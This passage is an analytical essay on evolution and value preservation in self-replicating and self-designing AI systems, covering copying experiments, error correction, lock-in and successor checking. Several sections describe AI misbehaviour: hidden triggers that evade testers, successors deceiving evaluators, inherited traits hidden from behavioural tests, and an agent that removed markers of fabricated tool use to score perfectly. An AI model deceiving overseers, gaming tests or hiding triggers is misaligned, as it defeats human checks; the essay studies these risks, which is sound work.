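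The third lineage carried a table of 64 letters that controls a player in a simple video game. The player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A blind spot between its sensors makes the two look alike at a single glance, so a perfect player must remember what it has seen. Selection depended only on the game score. The genome also trained its models on deliberately varied versions of the table, so offspring differed from their parent in about 4 of the 64 letters. Of 20 offspring, 16 had no changes outside the table.

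The table began with a score of 47.5%, about what a random table would get. After 8 steps it scored better than any player without memory could, and at step 107 it was perfect. When a program varied the table instead of a language model, the same selection procedure improved it about as fast.

Other parts of this genome deteriorated while the score rose. A mutation at step 2 made training run longer than necessary in two of three models, which doubled the computation needed to make a copy. At step 97, the part that varied the table could no longer write three of its twelve letters. Neither change lowered the game score, so selection did not remove them.

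Hintze concludes that selected content adapts while the rest drifts. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a perfect table would have lasted, because it follows the lineage only to step 107. With 4 changes expected among 64 letters, only about 2% of offspring would have an identical table, so most batches of 20 would contain none. By Eigen's reasoning, choosing the best of 20 offspring can preserve at most about 50 letters at this error rate. The perfect score could therefore last only if many letters did not affect it, or if the variation decreased.

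### When the weights are the genome

Hintze also tried the opposite arrangement, in which a model inherits its weights and writes a program that copies them with a few random changes. The program contains a table for the same game. A mistake in writing the program can affect the model's score and how it makes its child, but the child inherits only the weights.

At each of four mutation rates, 100 populations of 100 models evolved for up to 5,000 generations. Each model had 10,761 weights, so the average number of changed weights per copy was 10,761 times the mutation rate.

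| Mutation rate per weight | Changed weights per copy | Copies with no change | Populations that died out | Working models at the end | Average game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.08 | 34% | 75 | – | 57% |
| 0.00003 | 0.32 | 72% | 12 | 26% | 59% |
| 0.00001 | 0.11 | 90% | none reported | 61% | 60% |
| 0.000003 | 0.03 | 97% | none reported | 75% | 57% |

About 90% of the models worked at the beginning, and the populations deteriorated from there even at the lowest mutation rate. The game score started at 50% and rose little. The best population reached 77%, while the lineage that varied only its table reached a perfect score. Hintze attributes the difference to where the mutations fall. Random changes to the weights affect everything the model writes, and 70% of its text is the program, where a mistake is usually fatal.

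Mutation stopped in 12 of the populations at the highest rate. Nearly every working model in them wrote a program in which the instruction for changing the weights had become a comment, which the computer ignores. This change arose independently in each population. A model with the change has no defective mutants among its children, so it displaces models that still mutate.

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, had seen the same preference in digital organisms. The best rate for long-term adaptation was about 4.6 mutations per genome, but organisms with this rate lost all 50 contests against otherwise identical ones that never mutated, in fewer than 40 generations. Harmful mutations reduce the number of offspring at once, while useful ones may take a long time to appear.

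How low the mutation rate can fall depends on how copying works. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, each network has to learn to copy its genome. The rate fell 175-fold over 6,000 generations but was still 0.04 mutations per copy. A program that copies weights can reach a mutation rate of zero by losing a single instruction.

Hintze tried to prevent this by not letting models identical to their parents reproduce. All 80 populations under this rule died out. At the lowest mutation rate, extinction was almost inevitable, because only about three of 100 children would differ from their parents, and in one generation out of 25 none would.

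A gentler remedy is to add a little noise to every copy, which keeps adaptation possible but rules out exact copying. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, using networks that generate the changes to their own offspring and can adjust the size of those changes. Because of the noise, a lineage that has reduced its own variation to zero can increase it again. When the researchers reversed the controls of a simulated cart and later restored them, variation rose after each change and the best networks regained a perfect score in all ten runs.

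### Why the populations died out

The extinctions were not error catastrophes, because no working model was left to replace the ancestor.

The ancestor was not beyond the extinction threshold either. In every generation the software refilled all 100 places from the remaining working models, so a single intact ancestor could have 100 children. Even at the highest mutation rate, about 34 of them would inherit its weights unchanged, and most of these would work, which is more than enough to sustain the population.

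Hintze calls the process mutational meltdown, and the timing supports this. At the highest rate, half of the extinctions took more than 1,300 generations, which suggests that damage built up slowly. Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, give a condition for a population to lose its mutation-free members quickly:

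K·e^(−U(1 − s)/s) < 1.

K is the population size, U is the average number of harmful mutations per copy, and s is the fraction by which each one lowers reproduction. If every changed weight were harmful and K were 100, mutations that each lower reproduction by up to 19% would accumulate quickly at Hintze's highest mutation rate, but at the lowest rate only those that lower it by less than 0.7% would. This matches the order of the outcomes, though the real mutations differ widely in their effects.

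In the standard meltdown, the population shrinks. Hintze's experiment kept the number of places at 100, but fewer of the models worked, so there were fewer parents and chance had more influence. The probability that all 100 models fail in the same generation rises from 0.6% to 37% when each model's probability of working falls from 5% to 1%. Meltdown therefore seems to have brought these populations to an extinction threshold that their ancestor was far from.

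Selection for the game may have contributed. Each additional test case a model handled correctly raised its fitness by 20%, so eight more multiplied it by 4.3. A model with that advantage could spread even if three quarters of its children were defective.

Larger populations would provide a clear test to distinguish an error threshold from meltdown. As Wilke points out, the position of an error threshold depends only weakly on population size, whereas meltdown should take much longer in a population of thousands. Hintze did not vary population size. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, harmful mutations wiped out 47 of 100 populations of ten digital organisms and one of 100 populations of twenty, but none with thirty or more.

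### A larger model teaches its child

The last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters trained on about 36 trillion tokens. That much knowledge cannot fit into a short genome, and the model does not have its original training data, so its child had to learn from the parent's output.

Hintze first trained the parent to write a genome of 14,258 characters. The child began with random weights and learned to match the parent's predictions on up to 2 billion tokens of the parent's output. At regular intervals, it also practised writing the genome. At the end of training, 11 of the 16 copies it wrote were exact, and two more worked despite errors. If errors were independent, the child made about one mistake per 38,000 characters.

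The child's knowledge was much less complete. On seven standard tests, it recovered 36% of its parent's margin over chance. For example, on a test with four choices, where guessing would score 25%, a parent that answers 65% of questions correctly has a margin of 40 points. A child that recovered 36% of that margin would score about 39%.

| | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
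| Attempts at easy programming tasks that succeeded | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium tasks that succeeded | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts at hard tasks that succeeded | 34% | 0% |

The child kept half of the facts its parent was surest of and a quarter of the others. It agreed with its parent most often on text like the parent's output and least often on answers to factual questions. As in other chains of models, the child is least likely to learn what its parent rarely writes. More training would help, but Hintze's data cannot show how much, because a straight line fits them about as well as the best-fitting curve, which levels off at 41%.

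The experiment covers a single generation of children. The one grandchild received only 100 million tokens of training and had no working offspring. Even the 2-billion-token child took two days on a rented data-centre processor. The smallest model that wrote a working genome by itself had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, so the models that can design a replicator are so far too large to teach a child cheaply.

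### What the small models can show about values

The genome and the knowledge fared so differently because the child was trained repeatedly on the genome, a fixed text, but received the knowledge only through samples. An AI system could presumably pass on a written list of its values as reliably as the genome was copied. Whether its successor acted on the list would depend on what else the successor had learned, and Hintze's tests measured knowledge and skills, not values.

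Losses are also unusually easy to see in the small lineages. Anyone can compare a story or a list of facts with the original, letter by letter, but nobody knows how to do this with the values of a large network. The measured loss of 0.1% per step therefore cannot be used to estimate how fast values would change. The role of selection should still carry over to large networks. The game player improved until it played perfectly while other parts of its genome deteriorated, so a rising test score is no evidence that whatever the test leaves out is still there.

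Losses can slow over successive generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers passed a trait down ten generations of language models and measured how strongly it remained in each. Much of it disappeared in the first generation, but by the tenth the measure was still 0.575 of its original value and falling slowly. A curve fitted to these results predicts 0.45 after 100 generations, whereas a steady loss at the rate of the last two generations would leave about 0.23. The data come from only three chains of models and cannot show whether the trait would eventually vanish.

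The trait had also become harder to notice. When the researchers removed the standard instructions used during training, the tenth-generation models showed no sign of it in their answers, although the researchers could still measure it inside the models. A test of behaviour alone could therefore miss a value or flaw that a model has inherited.

Changes can also build up in one direction, unlike the scattered misspellings in Hintze's list of facts. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model trained over repeated rounds to predict text as it would have if given an extra harmless cue. All the training text was safe and generated by the model itself. The model refused harmful requests at first but became more misaligned with each round.

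## Exact digital copying and the long-term storage of values

Hintze showed with small models that a program can copy a model's weights without a single mistake, and any computer can do the same with any file. Eigen's model assumes an error rate above zero. If the rate is zero, Q equals 1, and a text survives an endless chain of copies even when nothing selects for it. An AI system's weights are a file that contains whatever values the system has, so those values could apparently last as long as there are computers to store them.

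In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply this fact to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people with AGI could preserve detailed goals without loss and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They regard the permanent preservation of bad values as a possible catastrophe.

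### Repair by majority vote

Computer memory occasionally fails, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit from 0 to 1. Such failures are so rare that most computers need little protection against them, but over millions of years they would add up. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and, for each bit, use the value that most of them share.

Suppose that we store a bit three times, and that each copy has a 1% chance of flipping within a year. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies have flipped. If the copies fail independently, the probability of this is

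3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two copies can flip, and the second covers the case where all three do. After the vote, the computer can overwrite any copy that disagrees with the majority, so that the next year starts with three identical copies again. The table shows how much this repair matters.

| Copies | Majority wrong after 1 year | After 100 years without repair | After 100 years with yearly repair |
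|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 43% | – |
| 3 | 0.03% | 40% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 36% | 0.003% |

After a century without repair, each copy is little more reliable than a coin toss, and extra copies hardly help. Gács (1986) argues more generally that stored information decays and needs active maintenance.

*AGI and Lock-in* cites a calculation of how well digital data could be preserved for a billion years. It assumes that each bit in ordinary computer memory has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping per day. A single unprotected bit would then have only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. With three copies, corrected daily by majority vote, a petabyte of data (8 million billion bits) would still pick up about two million errors. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

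Votes within one computer don't protect against an earthquake or a fire, so the calculation also assumes copies of the data at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing everything. If somebody replaces each lost site within a day, the chance that all five are ever lost at once is about 0.04% in a billion years. The whole scheme needs 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte of data. That would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but protecting a few essential files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would take comparatively little storage. The calculation assumes that the civilisation keeps supplying electricity and new hardware.

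### What Shannon and von Neumann proved

Repetition is a wasteful form of protection. Claude Shannon showed how much better one can do in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published in 1948. In his example, a channel carries 1,000 bits per second and gets 1% of them wrong. Shannon calculated that it delivers 919 bits of information per second, rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. An observer who could see both the original and the received message would have to send 81 bits per second, the difference between 1,000 and 919, to tell the receiver where the errors were.

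Shannon then proved that such an observer is unnecessary. With a suitable code, a sender can transmit at any rate below 919 bits per second and make errors as rare as desired. Above that rate, some errors are unavoidable. Sending everything three times would deliver only 333 bits per second and still leave 0.03% of them wrong, whereas a good code needs only about 9% more bits than the message. If the channel got 10% of bits wrong, the encoded message would have to be a little less than twice as long as the original. His proof gives no method for constructing such codes, but Finnveden and colleagues note that the best modern ones come close to his limit.

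Shannon assumed that encoding and decoding equipment never fails. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann dropped this assumption and treated error as an essential part of any real machine. He asked whether a machine could be reliable if all its parts sometimes failed, including those that corrected the others.

One of his methods represents each bit by a bundle of many wires instead of a single one. The bit is 1 if nearly all of the wires carry a 1, and 0 if hardly any do. Some wires will always be wrong, so the machine regularly refreshes the bundle. Suppose that each wire in the new bundle takes the majority value of three wires picked at random from the old one, using a component that gives the wrong answer with probability ε. If a fraction η of the old wires is wrong, the fraction in the new bundle is

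ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is 1%, this fraction settles at 1.03% and stays there however often the machine repeats the step. When ε is 10%, it settles at about 15%, and the majority is still right. If ε exceeds one in six, the fraction rises to one half and the bit is lost. These figures are for very large bundles; in a finite bundle the majority can still change by chance, but the risk falls exponentially as the number of wires grows.

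Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarize von Neumann's result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. This is true of the bundle, but a single component that reads the bundle at the end can still fail. Computer engineers have used the idea on a smaller scale. Lyons describes a computer in which three identical modules feed a voting circuit, and examines the effect of imperfect voting circuits.

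Von Neumann's threshold resembles Eigen's in that a small increase in the error rate can turn lasting preservation into complete loss. The two differ mainly in how they depend on length. Under Eigen's limit, L < ln σ/u, a genome a thousand times as long needs copying a thousand times as accurate. Von Neumann's limit of one in six applies to each component and is the same for short and long files. A longer file needs only slightly more redundancy. With a 1% error rate and a single majority vote, nine copies keep the expected number of wrong bits in a million-bit file near 0.01, and thirteen copies do about the same for a billion bits. Shannon's codes even work better for long messages than for short ones.

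Eigen's strands can't benefit from this, because selection acts on whole strands. A strand with 99 correct letters and one wrong letter succeeds or fails as a unit, and it can't compare its letters with those of other strands. A voting circuit takes the most common value at each position, as an outside observer of Eigen's population could, and writes it back into every copy. The circuit doesn't depend on a selective advantage, because it keeps whatever value is in the majority, so it also preserves a mistake once most copies contain it.

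*Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an essay on errors in people and machines, argues that a moderate amount of error correction is almost the same as an infinite amount. Reducing a component's error rate from 10% to 1% may take a lot of extra circuitry, but each further layer of correction takes little more. The essay concludes that an AI that designed itself could be almost free of serious errors whenever it chose to be.

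### Consulting a preserved mind

Storing values exactly is useful only if someone can apply them to cases that their owners never considered. This is hard to do with written texts. People can still read the Bible, but they can't ask the people who wrote it about technologies invented since. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds, such as detailed computer emulations of human brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the people they were to represent.

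When a new question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgement. Each question would go to a different fresh copy, so nothing one copy learned could influence the next. AI systems doing routine work could also return frequently to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. The proposal's authors acknowledge that if such minds have interests of their own, treating them this way could be a serious wrong.

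Even a fresh judge has to learn about the case before it, and what it learns might change its values. Error correction does not protect against this, because it ensures only that the computer stores data and runs programs correctly, and the values might change even when it does. The concepts in which the values are expressed may also lose their clear meaning. A judge preserved to protect democracy would have to decide what the word means in a society where voters can copy themselves.

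Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies of the judge and giving each a different summary of the case, with the arguments in a different order. The copies would then compare conclusions and could advise on how to brief further copies. The institution would have reason to suspect that values had drifted if the verdict depended on the order of the arguments, or if a less informed copy was shocked by an accurate account of what a better informed one had concluded.

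Voting among judges corrects errors much less effectively than voting among bits, because judges that are copies of one mind make many of the same mistakes. If each judge is wrong in 1% of cases and half of those cases mislead every judge, the majority is wrong at least 0.5% of the time, no matter how many judges vote.

An institution that couldn't resolve a disagreement could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and keep its systems away from whatever caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no new kind of case arose. Given all these options, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift. They are less confident of this than of exact storage, and they say they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

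### What error correction needs

Error correction requires a reference copy, or enough good copies to reconstruct it. It also requires a rule for deciding which differences are errors, and machinery that makes the repairs and keeps working. A stored file meets all these conditions, because every bit that differs from the reference is wrong and computers can find and replace it.

Engineers can keep copying machinery accurate more easily than natural selection can. Living cells also correct copying mistakes, but only selection maintains their repair enzymes, and it acts on the errors that remain after repair. If a species acquired an almost perfect error-correcting code, mutations that made the rest of its copying machinery less accurate would do hardly any harm. They could accumulate until the error rate after correction was back at the drift barrier. Engineers, by contrast, can test each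 part against its specification and replace it long before its faults affect the data.

A successor with a new architecture and new training fails the other two conditions. It may have ten times as many weights as the old system, with no correspondence between individual weights in the two. Even if the architecture stays the same, further training changes weights throughout the network, and nobody can yet reliably tell which changes add abilities and which alter values. Restoring the old weights would undo both. Developers want a successor to differ from the original, so they can't treat every difference as an error.

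Correcting errors in stored values would require a rule for telling a loss of values from an improvement in knowledge or skill. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* concedes that, for human-like thinking, defining "error" in general is as hard as formally specifying AI. The theorems of Shannon and von Neumann don't help with this, since they assume that each bit has a correct value.

Developers could avoid the problem by copying the system they already have instead of ever building a successor. Like the self-copying programs that stopped mutating, the system would then be safe from copying errors but unable to improve. This would work only if nobody else displaced it with a better system. *AGI and Lock-in* deals with that danger by assuming an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which could prevent others from building rivals.

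### Errors in the world

Remmelt, a writer on AI risk, and the engineer Forrest Landry object more broadly that correcting an AI system's bits does not correct its effects on the world, and that no other method can correct those effects reliably enough.

Their argument starts from the difficulty of defining an error. A flipped bit can be identified by comparing it with a reference copy, but a wrong output is harder to define. The word "kill" in a model's answer may be a threat or may refer to blocking a bill in parliament. A network may also behave well until it encounters a particular trigger, which testers may have no practical way of finding even if they can inspect every weight. Remmelt and Landry are most concerned about a fully autonomous AI that runs its own mines, factories and power stations and keeps changing its software and hardware. For such a system, an error could be any harmful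 combination of effects on its surroundings, and there is no reference copy of the world to compare them with.

To control these effects, the system would have to measure them, predict their consequences, compare them with its goals and correct them. Remmelt and Landry argue that it would miss something at every step, and that adding components creates new interactions faster than it adds the ability to monitor them. Meanwhile, variants of code or hardware whose side effects happened to help them persist would become more common. Machines need different physical conditions from people, so in their view this selection would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Remmelt gives a similar figure but leaves calculating the rates to others.

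Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that this overstates what error-correcting codes are supposed to do. The codes don't prevent changes that come from learning, but they can preserve a program unchanged for a very long time, and that program can evaluate the changes.

Other critics doubted that selection would get started. If codes remove nearly all variation, selection has little to act on, and a single AI with no competitors would be under little pressure to evolve. An unchanging core could control the parts that do change, much as an immune system controls tumours. Some critics accept that the process is possible in principle but expect it to be too slow to matter before the Sun destroys the Earth. Remmelt answers that the parts of a single AI could still compete with one another, and that a code for one communication channel can't cover the countless physical ways in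 which a machine affects its surroundings. The comparison with cancer also supports Remmelt, because a species survives when a tumour escapes the immune system and kills one person, whereas a single AI would have to succeed every time.

The first part of the objection is right, and *AGI and Lock-in* makes much the same point about values that change through correct processing. The prediction that control must fail needs more support than Remmelt and Landry give it. A controller doesn't have to follow every effect to limit the important ones. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without tracking air molecules. Remmelt describes the issue as whether the possible amount of control exceeds the necessary amount, but nobody has estimated either amount.

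The argument about selection depends on how well the system can detect harmful variants. Suppose that such a variant multiplies σ times as fast as the rest and that checks remove a fraction c of its copies in each generation. It spreads only if

σ(1 − c) > 1.

Checks would stop a variant with a 10% advantage if they caught more than 9.1% of its copies. They would have to catch more than half to stop a variant that multiplies twice as fast as the rest. If the checks never recognise the variant, even a tiny advantage lets it spread. Remmelt and Landry therefore need to show that some harmful variants remain undetectable and pass this property on to their copies. The hidden trigger example suggests that this is possible, but doesn't show how common such variants would be or whether they would also multiply faster.

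### An old system that checks new ones

Shulman's reply suggests a compromise. Developers would let AI systems change from one generation to the next but keep one early, trusted system unchanged, which would have to approve each successor. Errors could then accumulate in the successors but not in the system that approves them.

The preserved system would also supply the missing definition of an error. In the hierarchy that Finnveden and colleagues describe, central judges interpret the institution's values. Other systems test whether a new AI can predict the judges' decisions and whether it intends to follow them. Testers can check the predictions against real decisions, so a successor of any design could take that part of the test. Intentions are much harder to test, because a capable system could predict every decision correctly without intending to follow any of them.

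Testers at least as capable as the system they test can notice any clue that would reveal the test to it and recognise when its actions would cause harm. Finnveden and colleagues rely on this in most of their proposals, but they acknowledge that an aligned AI may not understand a much more capable AI's intentions or the consequences of its actions.

A preserved checker doesn't deteriorate, but it becomes less effective as the systems it tests become more capable. In the earlier example of a single line of AI systems, where a faithful builder succeeds 90% of the time, a test that passed 1% of unfaithful candidates gave the line a 95% chance of still being faithful after 50 generations. If that 1% instead doubles with every generation, the test passes every candidate by the eighth. The chance that the line is still faithful is then 87% after seven generations, 64% after ten and less than 1%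 after 50. The doubling is only an assumption, but the chance would eventually fall this low with any checker that becomes useless.

A weaker system can sometimes judge a stronger one, because recognising a mistake is often easier than producing the right answer. The optimism in *Increasingly bizarre typos?* is based on this, and the paper cites P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that for some problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. If a successor has to justify its plans step by step, an old system may be able to check plans it could never have devised.

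The same difference in difficulty between recognising something and finding it can also help a dishonest successor. Suppose that it behaves well until someone shows it the two prime factors of a very large number. It can recognise them with a single multiplication, but testers who can't factor the number cannot present the trigger. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses this kind of case and suggests supervising systems whenever they receive an input that nobody could have tested.

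It also suggests that many copies of a trusted AI could each study a small part of the successor's network, looking for signs of hidden goals or of attempts to work out whether it is being tested. This might reveal a trigger that behavioural tests would miss. But larger networks may be harder to understand, and the authors are unsure how well the method would work. They think an institution willing to give up a lot for understandable systems would more likely than not succeed.

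Another option is to improve the checkers too. Each new system would be only slightly more capable than its checkers, and many checkers with more computing power would examine each of its decisions together. Once they approved it, copies of it could help check the next system. But the standards would then also have to pass from one generation of checkers to the next. If each generation has a 99% chance of keeping the old standards, the chance that they survive 50 generations is 61%.

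The developers could also keep every earlier checker and require all of them to agree. An older checker could then block any flaw it recognised, even if a newer one had drifted and approved it. The drifted checker could still let through flaws too subtle for all the older ones, and these become more likely as the systems improve. An early checker might also reject a successor for an opinion that the checker would have accepted if it had known more.

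The gap disappears if nobody builds an AI more capable than its checkers. Finnveden and colleagues think human-level AI would be enough to run the kind of institution they describe, and that such an institution might ban anything stronger. A company can't make that choice alone when its competitors release a more capable model every few months.

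## AI systems that design their successors

The copying errors in Eigen's model are random, and most do damage because a good sequence can get worse in many more ways than it can get better. By contrast, an AI system that designs its successor chooses most of the changes. Its mistakes may also be biased in the same direction each time, because they come from the same goals, training and blind spots.

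Geneticists use a formula called the Price equation to separate the effect of selection from the effect of such changes. Let z be any trait expressed as a number, f an individual's reproduction rate and f̄ the average rate. In one generation, the average of z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E(z′ − z).

The covariance measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait reproduce faster. The other term is the average difference between offspring (z′) and parent (z), counting each parent once per offspring.

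Suppose that half of a population of AI systems is faithful and that faithful systems reproduce 10% faster. Selection alone raises their share by 2.4 percentage points in one generation. If 5% of their successors are unfaithful, the share loses 2.6 points, slightly more than selection added. But if 3% of the successors of unfaithful systems are also faithful, the share gains 1.4 points and grows overall. The last term of the equation is always a loss near Eigen's master sequence, but design could turn it into a gain or a much larger loss.

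### Searching for the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares the speed of random and directed change. In each generation of their model, one of two actions succeeds, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success. Lo and Zhao raised one action's chance of success from 40% to 60% when only one individual in 10,000 was suited to the new conditions.

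Selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss in growth. When individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned, it took 22 generations. When each generation also tried a new variant before learning, it took about six.

Lo and Zhao then gave the search and the learning a wrong target. Behaviour approached it as quickly as it had approached the right one, and trying more variants sped this up. The population recovered because a separate lineage had kept the right behaviour and eventually outgrew the rest. If the right share is 60% and the target is 50%, that lineage would need roughly 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. With a target of 55%, it would need about 1,800, because a smaller error reduces growth less and so selection takes longer to correct it.

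### A tree of programs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, replaces random mutation with design. All possible programs form an endless branching tree. No branch leads back to an earlier point, so even an exact copy counts as a new program one generation later. The probability that a program will design a particular successor depends only on how the program works. Humans control fitness, which here means the amount of computing power they give to a program's successors.

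Unlike Eigen's population, which settles into a fixed mixture of sequences, a population on this tree keeps moving to new programs, and its fitness need not rise. If every program designed only one successor, slightly less fit than itself, fitness could fall towards zero because there would be no alternative successors to select from.

A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to the success of its line. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line has three members and B's has one. By the third generation, B's line leads by four to three and keeps doubling. Survival of the flattest has a similar cause, since the quality of the offspring matters more than the parent's replication speed.

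Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size that a program's line would reach after s generations with no cap on the total population, the lineage exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞,

or the average factor by which the line grows per generation. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. The average is a geometric one, so a line whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, not 2.5. Some lines fluctuate in ever longer cycles and have no limit, and for these Harris defines an upper and a lower exponent.

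A descendant's exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but not higher, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. A line whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

One of Harris's examples starts with a program of fitness 1. Each design step then raises or lowers fitness with equal probability, by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. The original program has an exponent of 2, the fitness that a line would approach if it improved at every step. A line whose first step lowers fitness can never rise above 1. In the long run, only the line that improves at every step keeps its share.

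### A minimum rate of growth

Suppose that every program has a probability of at least η (the Greek letter eta) of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program of fitness f then has, on average, at least ηf successors that match or surpass it. Each of those has at least ηf such successors of its own. After t generations the line has at least (ηf)^t members, so

g ≥ ηf.

Eigen's master sequence reproduces at the rate σ and copies itself exactly with probability Q, so it multiplies at the rate Qσ. In Harris's formula, η takes the place of Q and f the place of σ. A line is certain to take over if ηf is greater than the growth rate of the rest of the population. If that rate is 1, the condition is ηf > 1, which corresponds to Eigen's σQ > 1. But ηf is only the line's minimum growth rate, and the line can grow faster if some of its less fit members have very fit descendants.

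The probability η, unlike Eigen's Q, does not have to shrink as programs get longer. With an error rate of 1% per site, Q falls from 10% at 229 sites to 0.004% at 1,000. Computers can copy files without errors, so a program of any size can guarantee η = 0.1 by making an exact copy of itself its successor one time in ten. Harris's programs therefore face no limit like Eigen's on the length of what they pass on.

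AI systems also need not pass on anything in particular to their successors. A successor with entirely different goals counts towards η as much as an exact copy does, provided that humans give its successors as much computing power. Unlike Q, which measures whether a particular sequence survives, η measures only whether a level of performance does.

Even that level can fluctuate indefinitely. Harris describes a main line of fitness 1 that keeps producing less fit side lines, whose fitness alternates between zero and some fixed value. If that value and η are both 1/2, the population's average fitness eventually alternates forever between 0.4 and 0.625, and its geometric mean is 0.5, which equals the guaranteed minimum.

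### Locked copies

Harris obtains convergence by assuming a stronger condition, η-locking. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which is as fit as the original and produces only more copies like itself. A locked line loses nothing to failed designs, so it grows at the full rate f instead of ηf.

Let f* be the highest fitness that any chain of designs from the first program can reach or approach, and suppose that it is finite. At least a fraction η of the successors of unlocked programs are locked, and locked programs have only locked descendants. Unlocked programs as a group can therefore grow at a rate of at most (1 − η)f*. Locked lines with fitness above (1 − η)f* outgrow them, and the fittest locked lines outgrow the others, so the average fitness of the population converges to f*.

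With η = 0.1 and f* = 2, unlocked programs multiply by at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with fitness 1.9 grows tenfold relative to them about every 43 generations. Eventually almost every program is a locked copy that never designs anything new. Much the same happened in Hintze's populations of small models that lost the instruction for mutating.

The mathematics treats the population as infinitely divisible, so the unlocked remainder keeps searching for better programs however small it gets. In a real population, the last unlocked program could disappear long before the search found the best design. Fitness would then stay at the best level reached by then.

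Convergence can also fail if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its successors, including the failed ones, make up most of the next generation. Harris shows that programs of zero fitness can then repeatedly make up almost 1 − η of the population (almost 90% if η is 0.1), while average fitness keeps reaching new highs.

### Fitness and what people value

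A locked copy preserves its values because it preserves everything, but selection between locked lines depends only on their fitness. If a locked line of faithful systems had a fitness of 1.9 and an unfaithful line had a fitness of 2, the faithful line would keep all its values, but after 50 generations the ratio of its size to the unfaithful line's would have fallen to 8% of what it was at the start.

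To connect fitness with human interests, Harris gives each program a utility, its benefit to people, and defines μ(f) as the average utility of programs with fitness f. With η-locking, bounded fitness and a continuous μ, the expected utility of the population converges to μ(f*), which may be lower than the maximum of μ. For example, average utility might rise with fitness up to 8 and then fall, because programs gain the last few points by exploiting the rules for allocating computing power. If f* is 10, selection moves the population past the most useful programs, and its expected utility converges to μ(10).

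Programs that are safe on average can also include one that causes a disaster. If one program in a million is dangerous and ten million are running, at least one of them is almost certainly dangerous. Harris's result on utility does not cover cases where a single bad program can do unlimited harm, because even a vanishing share of such programs can then outweigh everything else.

In another version of the model, programs can gain fitness by deceiving their evaluators. A program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deception. Deception carries no fitness penalty, and the two traits change independently from parent to successor. With η-locking and bounded fitness, both contributions rise to their maximum, because the sum is highest only when both are. If capability can contribute up to 8 and deception up to 2, the best honest system has a fitness of 8 and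 the best deceptive one has 10. After 20 generations, the ratio of the honest line's size to the deceptive line's would be about 1% of its starting value.

This holds only if deception pays on balance. If evaluators caught and penalised it often enough, the same reasoning would favour honesty.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in a test. Lo and Zhao mention a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that showed when it had made up its use of a tool. Nobody knows how to turn faithfulness to human values into a computing task either, and a test that measures only capability gives faithful systems no advantage.

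The tree also leaves out much of what developers and AI systems could do. Developers can return to an earlier model or combine parts of several. AI systems might communicate, form alliances or adapt to the people who judge them.

### Breeding and its limits

As long as humans decide which programs have successors, the philosopher Maarten Boudry sees little reason to expect AI systems to become selfish. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* presents the argument, which he developed with Simon Friederich. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders with foresight choose traits such as docility. They agree that systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

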